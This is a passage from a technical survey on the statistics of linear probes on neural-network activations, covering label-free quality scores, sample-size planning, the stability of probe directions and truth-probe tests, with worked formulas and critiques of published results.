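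Adding training examples can also make an unpenalised probe temporarily worse. For 4,096 coordinates with equal variance, a label with a power of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the expected error is 0.6 with 2,048 examples. It rises to 1.0 with about 3,700 examples, no better than a constant score of zero, then falls to 0.1 with 8,192. Canatar and colleagues observed such peaks in error on images with noisy labels and found that a larger penalty reduces them.

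Their predicted curves closely matched the average error in experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The derivation assumes very large samples, but the match was good even for small ones. With few examples, individual probes' errors varied a good deal around the average, so the forecast describes a typical probe better than the particular one an auditor trains.

The formula predicts squared error, which can fall a long way without changing any of the probe's answers, and it covers ridge regression rather than logistic regression. The auditor also has to estimate $\bar w_\rho$ and $\sigma^2$ from a pilot sample of labelled examples, and the estimates will be poor for low-variance directions. A simpler method is to train probes on 100, 200 and 400 of the pilot examples and extend the learning curve by eye, which takes seconds for a linear probe. The theory is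 most useful for explaining why the curve is flat or steep and judging whether it will stay that way.

### RankMe and alpha-ReQ

Labels are usually unavailable in self-supervised learning, where developers train an image network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. The training loss is a poor guide to the quality of the result, and a common failure is collapse, in which the outputs vary along only a few directions. Between 2022 and 2023, several groups proposed detecting collapse from the spectrum.

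Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, used the effective rank, a smooth count of the directions in use. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, and take the exponential of the entropy:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

(The original adds a tiny constant to each $p_i$.) If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is $k$. For the points on the circle it is 1.71 under any labelling. *Logic Before Language* (2026), a language-model study, uses the same name for a version computed from eigenvalues, so its figures are on a different scale from the original's. That version would give 1.32 here.

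The case for RankMe rests partly on Cover's 1965 theorem that randomly labelled points are more likely to be linearly separable when they span more dimensions. Garrido and colleagues also prove that the highest possible training accuracy increases with rank, but only until the rank exceeds the number of classes. A truth probe has two classes, so this second argument gives almost no reason to prefer a rank of 500 to a rank of 50.

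The RankMe paper tested its score on 110 networks and 11 datasets. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of labelled validation data lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. A high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient. On photographs of cars, for example, the best network trained with the VICReg method did not have the highest rank. The paper advises against using RankMe to compare networks trained by different methods.

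Alpha-ReQ, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how fast the eigenvalues decline. It assumes a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue, and treats $\alpha$ close to 1 as ideal. The motivation is a theoretical result about linear regression in infinitely many dimensions. To estimate $\alpha$ one plots the eigenvalues against their rank on logarithmic axes and fits a straight line, a method that *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2023) describes as inaccurate. The choice can go badly wrong. When Garrido and colleagues used alpha-ReQ to select VICReg's learning rate, the resulting network's embeddings supported an ImageNet accuracy of 36.2%, against 59.7% for the one that RankMe selected.

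### LiDAR and the cases where rank misleads

A linear map can give activations almost any spectrum without adding information, and even a random network can have a high effective rank. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, therefore tried to count only the directions that distinguish one image from another. They treat each image as a class of its own, whose members are altered copies of it. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance of the class means, and $\Sigma_w$ the average covariance of the copies around their own mean, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. LiDAR is the effective rank of

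$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2},$$

computed from its eigenvalues. A direction counts for little if copies of one image differ along it as much as different images do. Apart from the small added term, stretching or shrinking an axis doesn't change the result, because it affects both covariances equally.

The table shows how well each score ranked networks by the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. I-JEPA and data2vec train two copies of the network, and the LiDAR figures come from the copy on which LiDAR did better.

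| Training method | RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 0.81 |

A $\tau$ of 0.21 means that RankMe ordered only about 60% of the VICReg pairs correctly. It had done better early in training, with a $\tau$ of 0.45 after 20 epochs. For I-JEPA, rank rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, and the networks reached their best accuracy far from the point of highest rank. The I-JEPA network with the highest RankMe had a probe accuracy of 56.8%. Selecting by LiDAR gave a network with 67.9%, and the best available had 70.6%.

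Part of LiDAR's advantage seems to come from the altered images rather than from the formula. Computing RankMe on altered images raised its $\tau$ for I-JEPA from 0.58 to 0.75. When Thilak and colleagues drew the training settings at random instead of from a grid, this version of RankMe did best, at 0.90. They also report that LiDAR sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy, especially for VICReg with high-dimensional outputs. For text, an auditor would have to decide what counts as an altered copy. Paraphrases are an obvious candidate, but the score would depend on which paraphrases the auditor chose.

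### Larger tests in 2026

Later tests were less favourable to the spectral scores. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 vision models on six main datasets, using a least-squares probe. Across all the models, the rank correlation between RankMe and probe accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46, depending on the dataset. The correlation for alpha-ReQ was insignificant on almost all the datasets. On three datasets, accuracy tended to fall as $\alpha$ approached 1 among models with $\alpha$ below 1, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

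Within a single architecture, RankMe looked much better. Its correlations were significantly positive in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, and eight were above 0.8. But when Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of coordinates, only one of the 24 correlations remained significantly positive. For RegNet models on CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.90 to −0.54. Most likely, RankMe was largely measuring size, since larger models have both more coordinates and better accuracy. These results may not apply to RankMe as originally proposed, because the study computed it on the networks' final features, whereas Garrido and colleagues used the output of an extra module that developers discard after training.

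Intrinsic dimension, which is not a spectral score, was the most reliable score in the comparison. It estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the activations locally, based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Lower values went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76, but even this relation was insignificant for ResNet models on four of the six.

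*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores can choose which layer of a language model to probe, using 25 text models and 13 datasets. In 383 comparisons on encoders (models such as BERT that read the whole text at once), always choosing the best layer would have raised performance by 3.00 points over the last layer. Choosing the layer with the highest RankMe raised it by 0.45 points. Several other measures, including the participation ratio and the condition number, did worse than always using the last layer.

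Batra and colleagues' own index combines four terms and gained 1.20 points. It favours layers with a high effective rank, a poor fit to a power law, well-conditioned and locally spread-out activations, and a position about four fifths of the way through the network. Without the depth preference, which does not depend on the spectrum, the gain was 0.73 points. The preference for a poor fit is awkward for alpha-ReQ, which assumes a power law. In their tests, the quality of the fit also predicted a layer's usefulness better than the exponent's distance from 1 did. They fitted no coefficients, but they compared alternative forms of the index on the same 383 cases, so the gain on new models could be smaller.

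The results provide little evidence about the generative models that auditors mostly probe. For decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, the index gained 0.11 points in 48 comparisons. The four models had at most about 500 million parameters, and the only tasks were multiple-choice questions. On a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, the gain was 0.89 points, but from only six comparisons. An auditor who has labels can train a probe at every layer and choose the best one by cross-validation, so choosing a layer without labels matters mainly when the task is not yet known.

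### H-score and LogME

Two older scores use the activations and the labels together but avoid training a classifier step by step. Their purpose is to choose among pretrained models for a new task. The H-score, which dates from 2019, is

$$H = \text{tr}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\, \Sigma_z\right),$$

in the notation of *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection* (2023), where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\Sigma_z$ is their covariance after replacing each activation by the mean of its class. For two classes, $H$ equals the share of the label's variance that a linear regression explains. In the two-cloud example it is 0.5, because the class means account for 1 of the 2 units of variance in the vertical direction.

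The inverse of $\Sigma$ makes the score unreliable in high dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 examples, even random labels would get an $H$ of about 0.5, and with fewer examples than coordinates they would typically get 1. *Newer is not always better* (2021) replaced the covariance with a shrinkage estimate, which raises the smallest eigenvalues. In many of its experiments, this turned the H-score from a weak baseline into one of the best scores. *PACTran* (2022) objects instead that the H-score is optimal for a least-squares loss, which few people use for classification.

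LogME guards against overfitting by averaging over all possible probes instead of taking the best one. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, assume that the weights $w$ are normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\alpha$, and that the labels equal the probe's scores plus normal noise with variance $1/\beta$. With $F$ as the matrix of activations, the score is the highest average log-probability of the labels that any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can achieve:

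$$\text{LogME} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\alpha,\beta}\, \log \int p(w \mid \alpha)\; p(y \mid F, w, \beta)\; dw.$$

The integral has an exact solution, and a few rounds of updating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are usually enough to find the maximum. (Here $\alpha$ is unrelated to the exponent in alpha-ReQ.)

The average probe under this model is a ridge probe with penalty $\alpha/\beta$, so LogME depends on the same eigenvalues and label projections as the learning curve, but it adapts the penalty to the task. Suppose that in the circle example either the wide or the narrow direction accounts for 90% of the label's squared length. LogME is then close for the two labellings, about −0.33 for the wide one and −0.35 for the narrow one, because it sets the penalty to about 0.2 for the wide labelling and 0.02 for the narrow one. With a penalty as weak as 0.02, the probe would keep nearly all the signal in the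 narrow direction. The 45% in the earlier calculation is therefore due as much to a poor choice of penalty as to a poor representation.

You et al. compared LogME scores with the accuracy of ten image models after fine-tuning on nine datasets. The weighted Kendall's $\tau$ between the two was 0.7 or 0.8 on most datasets. LogME also ranked eight language models in exact order of their accuracy after fine-tuning on three of seven text-classification tasks. Scoring one image model took 50 seconds, while fine-tuning it with a search over training settings took almost two days. You et al. fine-tuned the whole network in all these tests, so the results do not directly show how well LogME predicts the accuracy of a probe on frozen activations.

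### Rankings that change with the test

*How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) investigated why published comparisons of these scores contradicted one another. It built 715,000 experiments by varying the set of candidate models, the target dataset and the measure of success. Earlier papers had used at most about 500. Each experiment ranked five scores by how well they predicted accuracy after fine-tuning.

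The target dataset had the most effect on how the five scores ranked. When the task was to label every pixel of an image and only the target dataset changed, the rankings agreed with an average $\tau$ of 0.23. For example, LogME beat the H-score on one collection of street scenes but lost to it on a collection of mixed scenes. Agreement was higher for whole-image classification, with an average $\tau$ of 0.62.

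Even averaged over hundreds of thousands of experiments, the results favoured different scores for different tasks. LogME was the best score in 56% of the pixel-labelling experiments and 17% of the classification ones. $\mathcal{N}$LEEP, which sorts the activations into clusters and measures how well the clusters predict the labels, was best in 4% and 73%, respectively, and the H-score in 18% and 3%.

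Another experiment showed a flaw in a common way of testing such scores. Agostinelli and colleagues kept one model fixed and asked which of 100 tasks it would do best on, where each task was a random selection of classes from a larger dataset. When the tasks had different numbers of classes, counting the classes predicted accuracy with an average weighted $\tau$ of 0.87, while LogME scored −0.78. When every task had the same number of classes, LogME rose to 0.46. A validation study in which the tasks differ in some obvious way may therefore be a poor test of the score. A comparable mistake for probes would be to test a score on labels that range from trivially easy to nearly impossible, because almost any measure of difficulty would seem to work well on them.

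### More examples from the wrong source

All scores that use labels assume that future examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The learning-curve formula, for example, uses the same eigenvalues and ideal weights for training and use. The early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked negated statements backwards. In the formula, negation amounts to changing the sign of the important ideal weights $\bar w_\rho$. The learning curve for plain statements would keep improving with more examples and would not reveal this failure.

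The scores become useful again once an auditor has some labelled examples from the new source and is deciding whether to train a new probe. For example, the old probes fail on sycophantic lying, but a new one can succeed. The auditor could compute alignment on a first batch of labelled examples to estimate how many more are needed.

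## Sample size and the stability of the probe's direction

An auditor with a first batch of labelled examples also has to decide how far to trust its results. If one probe looks only slightly better than another, a second batch might reverse their order. Even if the accuracies are similar on the second batch, a probe trained on it might point in a different direction. Both problems depend on the number of labelled examples, whereas the sample size in the eigengap test's formula is the number of unlabelled activations.

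### Planning a comparison from a pilot study

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to choose the size of a probing dataset after a small pilot study. Their method compares two probes that differ in one respect, such as the network that supplies the activations. The researcher trains both probes on the pilot data and puts the difference in their accuracy into a bound from learning theory.

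The bound assumes that the probe comes from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible classifiers. Let $\hat f$ be the classifier in that set with the highest accuracy on $n$ training examples, and $f_*$ the one with the highest accuracy on the source as a whole. Except with probability $q$,

$$\left|\text{acc}(\hat f) - \text{acc}(f_*)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\mathcal{F}|/q)}{n}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues set the right-hand side to half the pilot difference and solve for $n$. If each probe performs within half that difference of its best possible performance, the ranking of the two probes cannot reverse. They use a very cautious $q$ of $10^{-8}$.

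To apply the bound, one has to count the classifiers in $\mathcal{F}$. A logistic probe on $D$ coordinates has $D + 1$ parameters, and a parameter stored in 32 bits can take $2^{32}$ values. Zhu and colleagues multiply these numbers and get $2^{32} \times (D+1)$ classifiers. But each parameter can take any of its values whatever the others are, so the possibilities multiply, just as a lock with two dials of ten digits has 100 combinations and not 20. The correct count is

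$$|\mathcal{F}| = \left(2^{32}\right)^{D+1} = 2^{32(D+1)}.$$

For $D = 4{,}096$ and a permitted error of 0.05, correcting the count raises the requirement from about 40,000 training examples to about 73 million. The paper also calculates that 65,536 examples limit the error to 0.039. With the correct count, the limit is 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1.

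The miscount also makes the published sample size requirement grow too slowly with activation width. Going from 768 to 4,096 coordinates raises it by about 3%, but should multiply it by more than five.

Training a linear probe does not require 73 million examples. The bound behind that figure has to hold for every source of data and every setting of the weights, so it greatly overestimates the number needed in any particular case. The published recommendations looked plausible only because the miscount offset much of that overestimate.

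### Simulated power

The other half of the paper does not depend on the bound. Zhu and colleagues estimated how many test examples a comparison needs by simulating McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same examples. Let $n_{10}$ be the number of examples that only the first probe gets right, and $n_{01}$ the number that only the second gets right. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{01} - n_{10})^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}},$$

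and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. (The paper writes the formula with proportions instead of counts, but then the statistic could never exceed 1.) Examples on which the probes are both right or both wrong drop out, since they say nothing about which probe is better.

The power of a statistical test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues estimated power by repeatedly drawing a portion of the test data, computing $\chi^2$ each time, and recording how often the result was significant. They pooled the counts from probes trained with several random seeds.

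The number of test examples needed varied greatly between comparisons. On a task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, 256 were enough to distinguish BERT from a copy damaged by brief training on scrambled sentences. The two differed in accuracy by 9 to 15 points. Comparing BERT with GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector, took more examples. BERT was more accurate at telling past tense from present, but adequate power required more than 1,024 examples, and 4,096 were enough. Even 16,384 were too few to distinguish a linear probe from a small neural network on the swapped-words task, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the two probes were effectively equivalent.

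They also present these results as support for the recommended training sizes, since every recommendation fell in the range with adequate power. This is a weak check, because recommendations that are always far too high will always pass it. For the damaged copy of BERT, the lowest recommendation was about 17,000 training examples, when about 1,000 had been enough. With the correct count, that recommendation would be about 6 million.

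For a probe audit, a rough formula can replace the simulation. If the two probes disagree about which examples they get right on a share $p$ of the test set, and their accuracies differ by $\Delta$, a power of 0.8 takes about

$$M \approx \frac{7.85\, p}{\Delta^2}$$

test examples. Suppose an activation probe scores 94% and a classifier that only reads the words of the prompt scores 92%. If only the probe is right on 4% of the examples and only the text classifier on 2%, then $p$ is 0.06 and the auditor needs about 1,200 examples. If the shares are 7% and 5%, the difference is still 2 points but the auditor needs about 2,400. Testing each classifier on its own separate sample would take about 2,550 examples per classifier, so it pays to use the same test set for both.

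Both the formula and the simulation depend on the true difference, which is unknown. A pilot study gives only a noisy estimate of it, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that estimate. In the comparison of BERT with GloVe, the difference was 3.55 points in one pilot sample and 0.91 in a larger one, so the recommended training size rose from about 300,000 to 4.6 million. A safer plan is to set $\Delta$ in advance to the smallest difference that would change the auditor's choice.

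### How far sampling noise turns a probe

Two probes can have the same accuracy and still point in different directions. We can calculate how much the directions differ for the simplest kind of probe, the difference-of-means probe. Its direction is the average activation of one class minus that of the other.

Suppose there are $n$ examples, half in each class, and the activations have $d$ coordinates. Within a class, every coordinate varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means. Each sample mean comes from $n/2$ examples, so each of its coordinates has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting one mean from the other adds the variances, and the estimated direction is

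$$\hat\delta = \delta + \varepsilon,$$

where each coordinate of the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $4\sigma^2/n$. Over all $d$ coordinates, the squared length of the noise is about $4d\sigma^2/n$. In many dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ form the short sides of a right-angled triangle with $\hat\delta$ as the long side. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is therefore about

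$$\cos(\hat\delta, \delta) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{4d\sigma^2}{n\lVert\delta\rVert^2}}}.$$

Two probes trained on independent samples have only $\delta$ in common, so the cosine between them is about the square of each probe's cosine with $\delta$. The signal-to-noise ratio along a probe's estimated direction is the ideal ratio multiplied by the probe's cosine with $\delta$, and this ratio determines the AUROC. The table uses $d = 4{,}096$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert = 2$, for which a probe aligned exactly with $\delta$ would have an AUROC of 0.92.

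| Labelled examples | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent probes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Two teams with 1,000 examples each would both report an AUROC of about 0.73, but their probes would be nearly perpendicular and would agree on only about 61% of statements. Both probes would be somewhat useful as detectors, but the teams couldn't claim to have found the direction in which the network represents the property.

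Real activations do not vary equally in every direction, but the formula needs only the total variance within the classes. If $r$ is the label's share of the total variance, it becomes

$$\cos(\hat\delta, \delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-r}{r\,n}}}.$$

In the example of the two flat clouds, $r$ is 1/11, so 200 statements give a cosine of 0.98. In the table, $r$ is 1/4,097, so reaching a cosine of 0.71 takes about 4,100 examples. An auditor can estimate $r$ from the labelled sample but should subtract about $1/n$ from the estimate, because the difference between the sample means accounts for about that share of the variance even when the labels are shuffled.

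When the spectrum is steep, two probes with a high cosine can still give different answers. In the birth-year experiment of Emneby and colleagues, the variance along the top principal component was about 6,700 times that along the probe's direction. If the probe turned one degree towards that component, its cosine with the old direction would be 0.9998, but the component would add about twice as much variance to the probe's scores as the original direction contributed. Conversely, two probes with a low cosine may give almost identical answers if they differ mainly in coordinates that hardly vary. An auditor who intends to use the probe as a monitor should therefore also correlate the two probes' scores on held-out examples.

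### Bootstrapping the direction

Usually the true direction is unknown and researchers have only one sample, so they bootstrap the probe instead of the second-moment matrix. They retrain the probe on each resampled dataset and measure the cosine between the new direction and the original.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested the stability of the directions of probes that detect six kinds of moral content, such as harm, unfairness and betrayal. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, and the activations of the main model, OLMo-2 1B, had 2,048 coordinates. The probes were 88% to 100% accurate on 16 held-out sentences, but with 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples, their directions might still have been mostly noise. Reblitz-Richardson therefore resampled the pairs 200 times and counted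 a direction as stable if the average cosine between the resampled directions and the full-sample direction exceeded 0.8. In the first six layers, the averages were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80. In the ten later layers, they were above 0.80 with one marginal exception.

These values are high partly because each new direction is compared with one from overlapping data. A bootstrap sample of 32 pairs contains about 20 of the original pairs, some repeated, so the two directions share much of their noise.

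For a difference-of-means probe, the effect is easy to calculate. Write $u$ for the squared length of the sampling noise divided by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The full-sample direction consists of $\delta$ and this noise. The bootstrap direction contains both of these and adds a second helping of noise of about the same size. The cosine between them, $c_{\text{boot}}$, therefore satisfies

$$c_{\text{boot}}^2 \approx \frac{1 + u}{1 + 2u}.$$

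Two independent samples share only $\delta$, so their cosine is $c_{\text{ind}} \approx 1/(1+u)$. Eliminating $u$ gives

$$c_{\text{ind}} \approx 2 - \frac{1}{c_{\text{boot}}^2}.$$

| Bootstrap cosine | Expected cosine between independent samples | Expected cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

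Pure noise thus produces a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71. The baseline is higher for a probe that separates its training examples with the widest possible margin, because duplicate examples do not affect it. On pure noise in many dimensions, such a probe's bootstrap cosine is roughly the square root of the share of distinct pairs, which is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$, the same as the threshold for stability. Reblitz-Richardson used logistic probes with a short training run, for which the baseline is probably between these two values.

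The moral probes worked on the held-out sentences, so their directions are not pure noise, but the noise they do contain affects comparisons between them. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of about 0.26 between the directions for different kinds of moral content, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, and concluded that the moral directions are distinct but share a component. Independent noise in two directions pulls the cosine between them towards zero. If both have a bootstrap cosine of 0.80, the table implies that the measured value is about 0.44 times the true one, so 0.26 would correspond to roughly 0.6. The shared component would then be larger than it appears, and the directions less distinct.

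The choice of method also moved the directions. On the same sentences, the logistic and difference-of-means directions had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.72 with each other. (Directions from a separate collection, with five vignettes for each kind of moral content, had cosines of 0.07 to 0.21 with the originals, but a comparison across datasets also involves a change of source.)

Auditors can avoid the problem of overlap by splitting the sample into two separate halves and training a probe on each. Each half has only $n/2$ examples, so the cosine $c_{\text{half}}$ understates the stability of the full-sample probe. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to judge the reliability of questionnaires, corrects for this:

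$$c_{\text{ind}} \approx \frac{2\,c_{\text{half}}}{1 + c_{\text{half}}}.$$

For example, if the directions from the two halves have a cosine of 0.5, the directions from two full samples should have a cosine of about 0.67. The formula is exact only in the simple model above. For other probes, it helps to run the same bootstrap with shuffled labels, which gives the noise baseline for that training procedure.

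### Changing the definition of the label

Resampling doesn't test the choice of what a label should cover, and people may disagree about it. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a truth probe depends on that choice. Its test, P-StaT, keeps the activations fixed and changes some of the labels.

The data cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. They include true statements, false statements and two kinds that are neither. Synthetic statements contain invented names that no model can have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Fictional statements come from books, films and games, such as one that places the cartoon town of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. As a control, Dies and colleagues added random vectors with the same mean and spread as real activations.

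They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one of the other groups as true, trained the probe again on the same examples, and compared the two probes' answers on true statements from the test set. If the first probe accepted a true statement and the second rejected it, they counted a retraction. The retraction rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{true statements accepted before and rejected after}}{\text{true statements accepted before}}.$$

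Whether retractions occur depends on where the relabelled group lies. In the example of the two clouds, true statements are centred at a height of 2 and false ones at 0. If the synthetic statements were centred at 1, labelling them true would lower the boundary, and the probe would still accept nearly all the true statements. If they were centred at −2, below the false statements, no horizontal line could separate both "true" groups from the false one. The new probe would have to misclassify one of the groups or change direction to use the other coordinate.

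In the first version of the study, from November 2025, relabelling the synthetic statements changed the probe's answer for about 5% of true statements about cities, 12% of those about medicines and 41% of those about words. Relabelling the fictional statements changed its answer for fewer than 10% in every subject. Dies and colleagues infer that unfamiliar content disturbs a model's representation of truth more than familiar fiction does.

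Group sizes may explain part of this pattern. The word data contained 3,500 synthetic statements and 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" examples were synthetic. The city data contained 1,752 synthetic statements and 2,768 true ones, and the fictional groups were smaller than the synthetic ones in every subject. Relabelling the random vectors changed about 3%, 4% and 7% of the answers, more than relabelling the fictional statements did for cities and medicines, so a flip rate of a few per cent is not evidence that the probe confuses two meanings.

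A revised version of the study uses 21 models instead of 16 and reports much lower retraction rates for the probes. Typical rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words, and rates for individual models were almost always below 10%. Under the same definition, the counts in the first version give a rate of 47% for words. The revision also adds a second group of synthetic statements, with names modelled on the fictional ones. Neither this addition nor the larger number of models seems enough to explain such a large drop, so the original figure of 41% should be treated with caution.

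Retractions do not necessarily mean that the probe or the network is at fault, because changing the definition of truth changes the probe's task. The test is most useful when an auditor cannot settle the definition. For instance, someone building a deception probe may not know whether role-play should count as deception. The auditor can train the probe both ways and check how many clear lies the two versions classify differently. If there are hardly any, the ambiguity matters little for clear lies.

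### Another training run of the network

A claim about how language models represent something should also hold after the network itself is retrained. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made it possible to test this for small models by training five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each. With the original runs, there are ten models of each size. The seed determines the initial weights and how the training text is shuffled into batches.

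On benchmark questions, models of the same size usually had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Their agreement settled at a Cohen's $\kappa$ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular options, this means two models would agree 62.5% of the time. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and poor final accuracy. A study that happened to use one of those two might have reached unusual conclusions.

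Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment. The probes' scores changed similarly across seeds during training. To see how the probes' directions changed, they measured the angle between the probes' subspaces at consecutive checkpoints of the same run and averaged it over the seeds. The angles were largest between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training.

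These angles compare only probes from the same seed. Two training runs can store the same information in different coordinates, so equally good probes from different runs could be perpendicular. One can compare the probes' scores across runs directly, but one has to align the two models' activations before comparing the probes' directions.

The angles within a run matter to a developer who updates a model and keeps the old probe. If the activations varied equally in all directions, a turn of 20 degrees would multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.94 and lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to 0.91. If a few directions held most of the variance, the drop could be far greater, as the birth-year example showed. Some of the 20 degrees may come from refitting the probe rather than from changes in the network. Training two probes on separate samples from the same checkpoint would show how much.

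### Stable detection of the wrong cue

A probe can pass all these tests by detecting something other than the intended property. Suppose that in the earlier calculation with 4,096 coordinates, all the malicious prompts come from one website, and its formatting moves the class means 20 apart instead of 2. With 1,000 examples, the cosine between the estimated and true directions rises from 0.44 to 0.98, and the AUROC is practically 1. The strong spurious cue makes the probe far more repeatable.

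In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested whether probes could identify who is to perform an action in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is to leave, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. The benchmark had 48 items in English, Chinese and German, and they trained each probe with three random seeds. The standard deviation of a probe's accuracy across the seeds was at most 0.064, or about three items.

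Lu and colleagues then held out each main verb in turn and tested the probes on verbs they had not seen in training. On sentences of the "promised" type, the probes for the six smaller models depended on the particular verb. Only the probe for the largest model, Qwen3-14B, worked on new verbs. Changing the random seed could not have revealed this dependence, since the same verbs appeared in training every time.

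The bootstrap has the same limitation when it resamples individual sentences. Resampling whole groups, such as all the sentences with a given verb or all the prompts from a given website, would reveal a cue that varies between groups, but not one that all the groups share.

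## Is the probed property a main direction of the representation?

A probe can give the same answers on every new sample, and for the right reason, even if the property plays only a small part in the representation. A claim such as "this network organises images by the positions of the objects in them" needs evidence about the representation's structure, and Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a linear probe's accuracy provides very little. They propose three other measurements: how well the property predicts the activations, whether it lies along the leading principal components, and whether the probe keeps working when conditions change.

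Most of their properties are numbers, such as coordinates, so they score predictions by $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The forward $R^2$ is the score of an ordinary probe, which predicts the property from the activations.

### Why random networks support accurate probes

Each coordinate of an untrained network's activations is a random function of the input, $\psi_\omega(x)$, where $\omega$ stands for the random weights behind it. If a property $z$ is smooth enough, it equals a weighted average over all the functions that such weights could produce:

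$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\, \psi_\omega(x)\right].$$

A real network contains only $d$ of these functions. A linear probe with weights proportional to $\beta(\omega_i)$ computes the average over that sample, and like any sample average it gets closer to the full one as $d$ grows. For $k$ properties, the total mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

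$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2 c^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

$K$ bounds the size of the random functions, and $c$ measures how complicated the property is relative to them. For example, with $k = 2$, $K = 1$ and $c^2 = 2$, 800 random coordinates give an error below 0.05 with 90% probability. These coordinates are untrained, so a high forward score in a wide enough network is not evidence that the network has learned to organise anything by the property.

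For a complicated property, "wide enough" may be wider than any real network. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) studied networks that make predictions from a set of examples in their input. A linear probe recovered the frequency of a sine wave with an average $R^2$ of 0.95 from five trained networks, but only 0.09 from the same five with random weights. In a related experiment, a nonlinear probe on random weights reached 0.99, so the information was present but not in linear form. A random-network baseline is therefore needed for each network and property to check whether randomness alone could explain a probe's success.

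### Predicting the activations from the property

Reverse predictivity measures how much of the activations' variance the property explains, by predicting the activations from the property instead of the property from the activations. The idea comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared image networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Good networks explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons often could not predict the networks' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

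For probes, a short list of known properties takes the place of the neurons. Write $f$ for the activations and $z$ for the properties. The reverse score is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2},$$

with the matrix $W$ and the constant $\mu$ that make the error smallest. It equals the variance that is linear in the properties, divided by the total variance.

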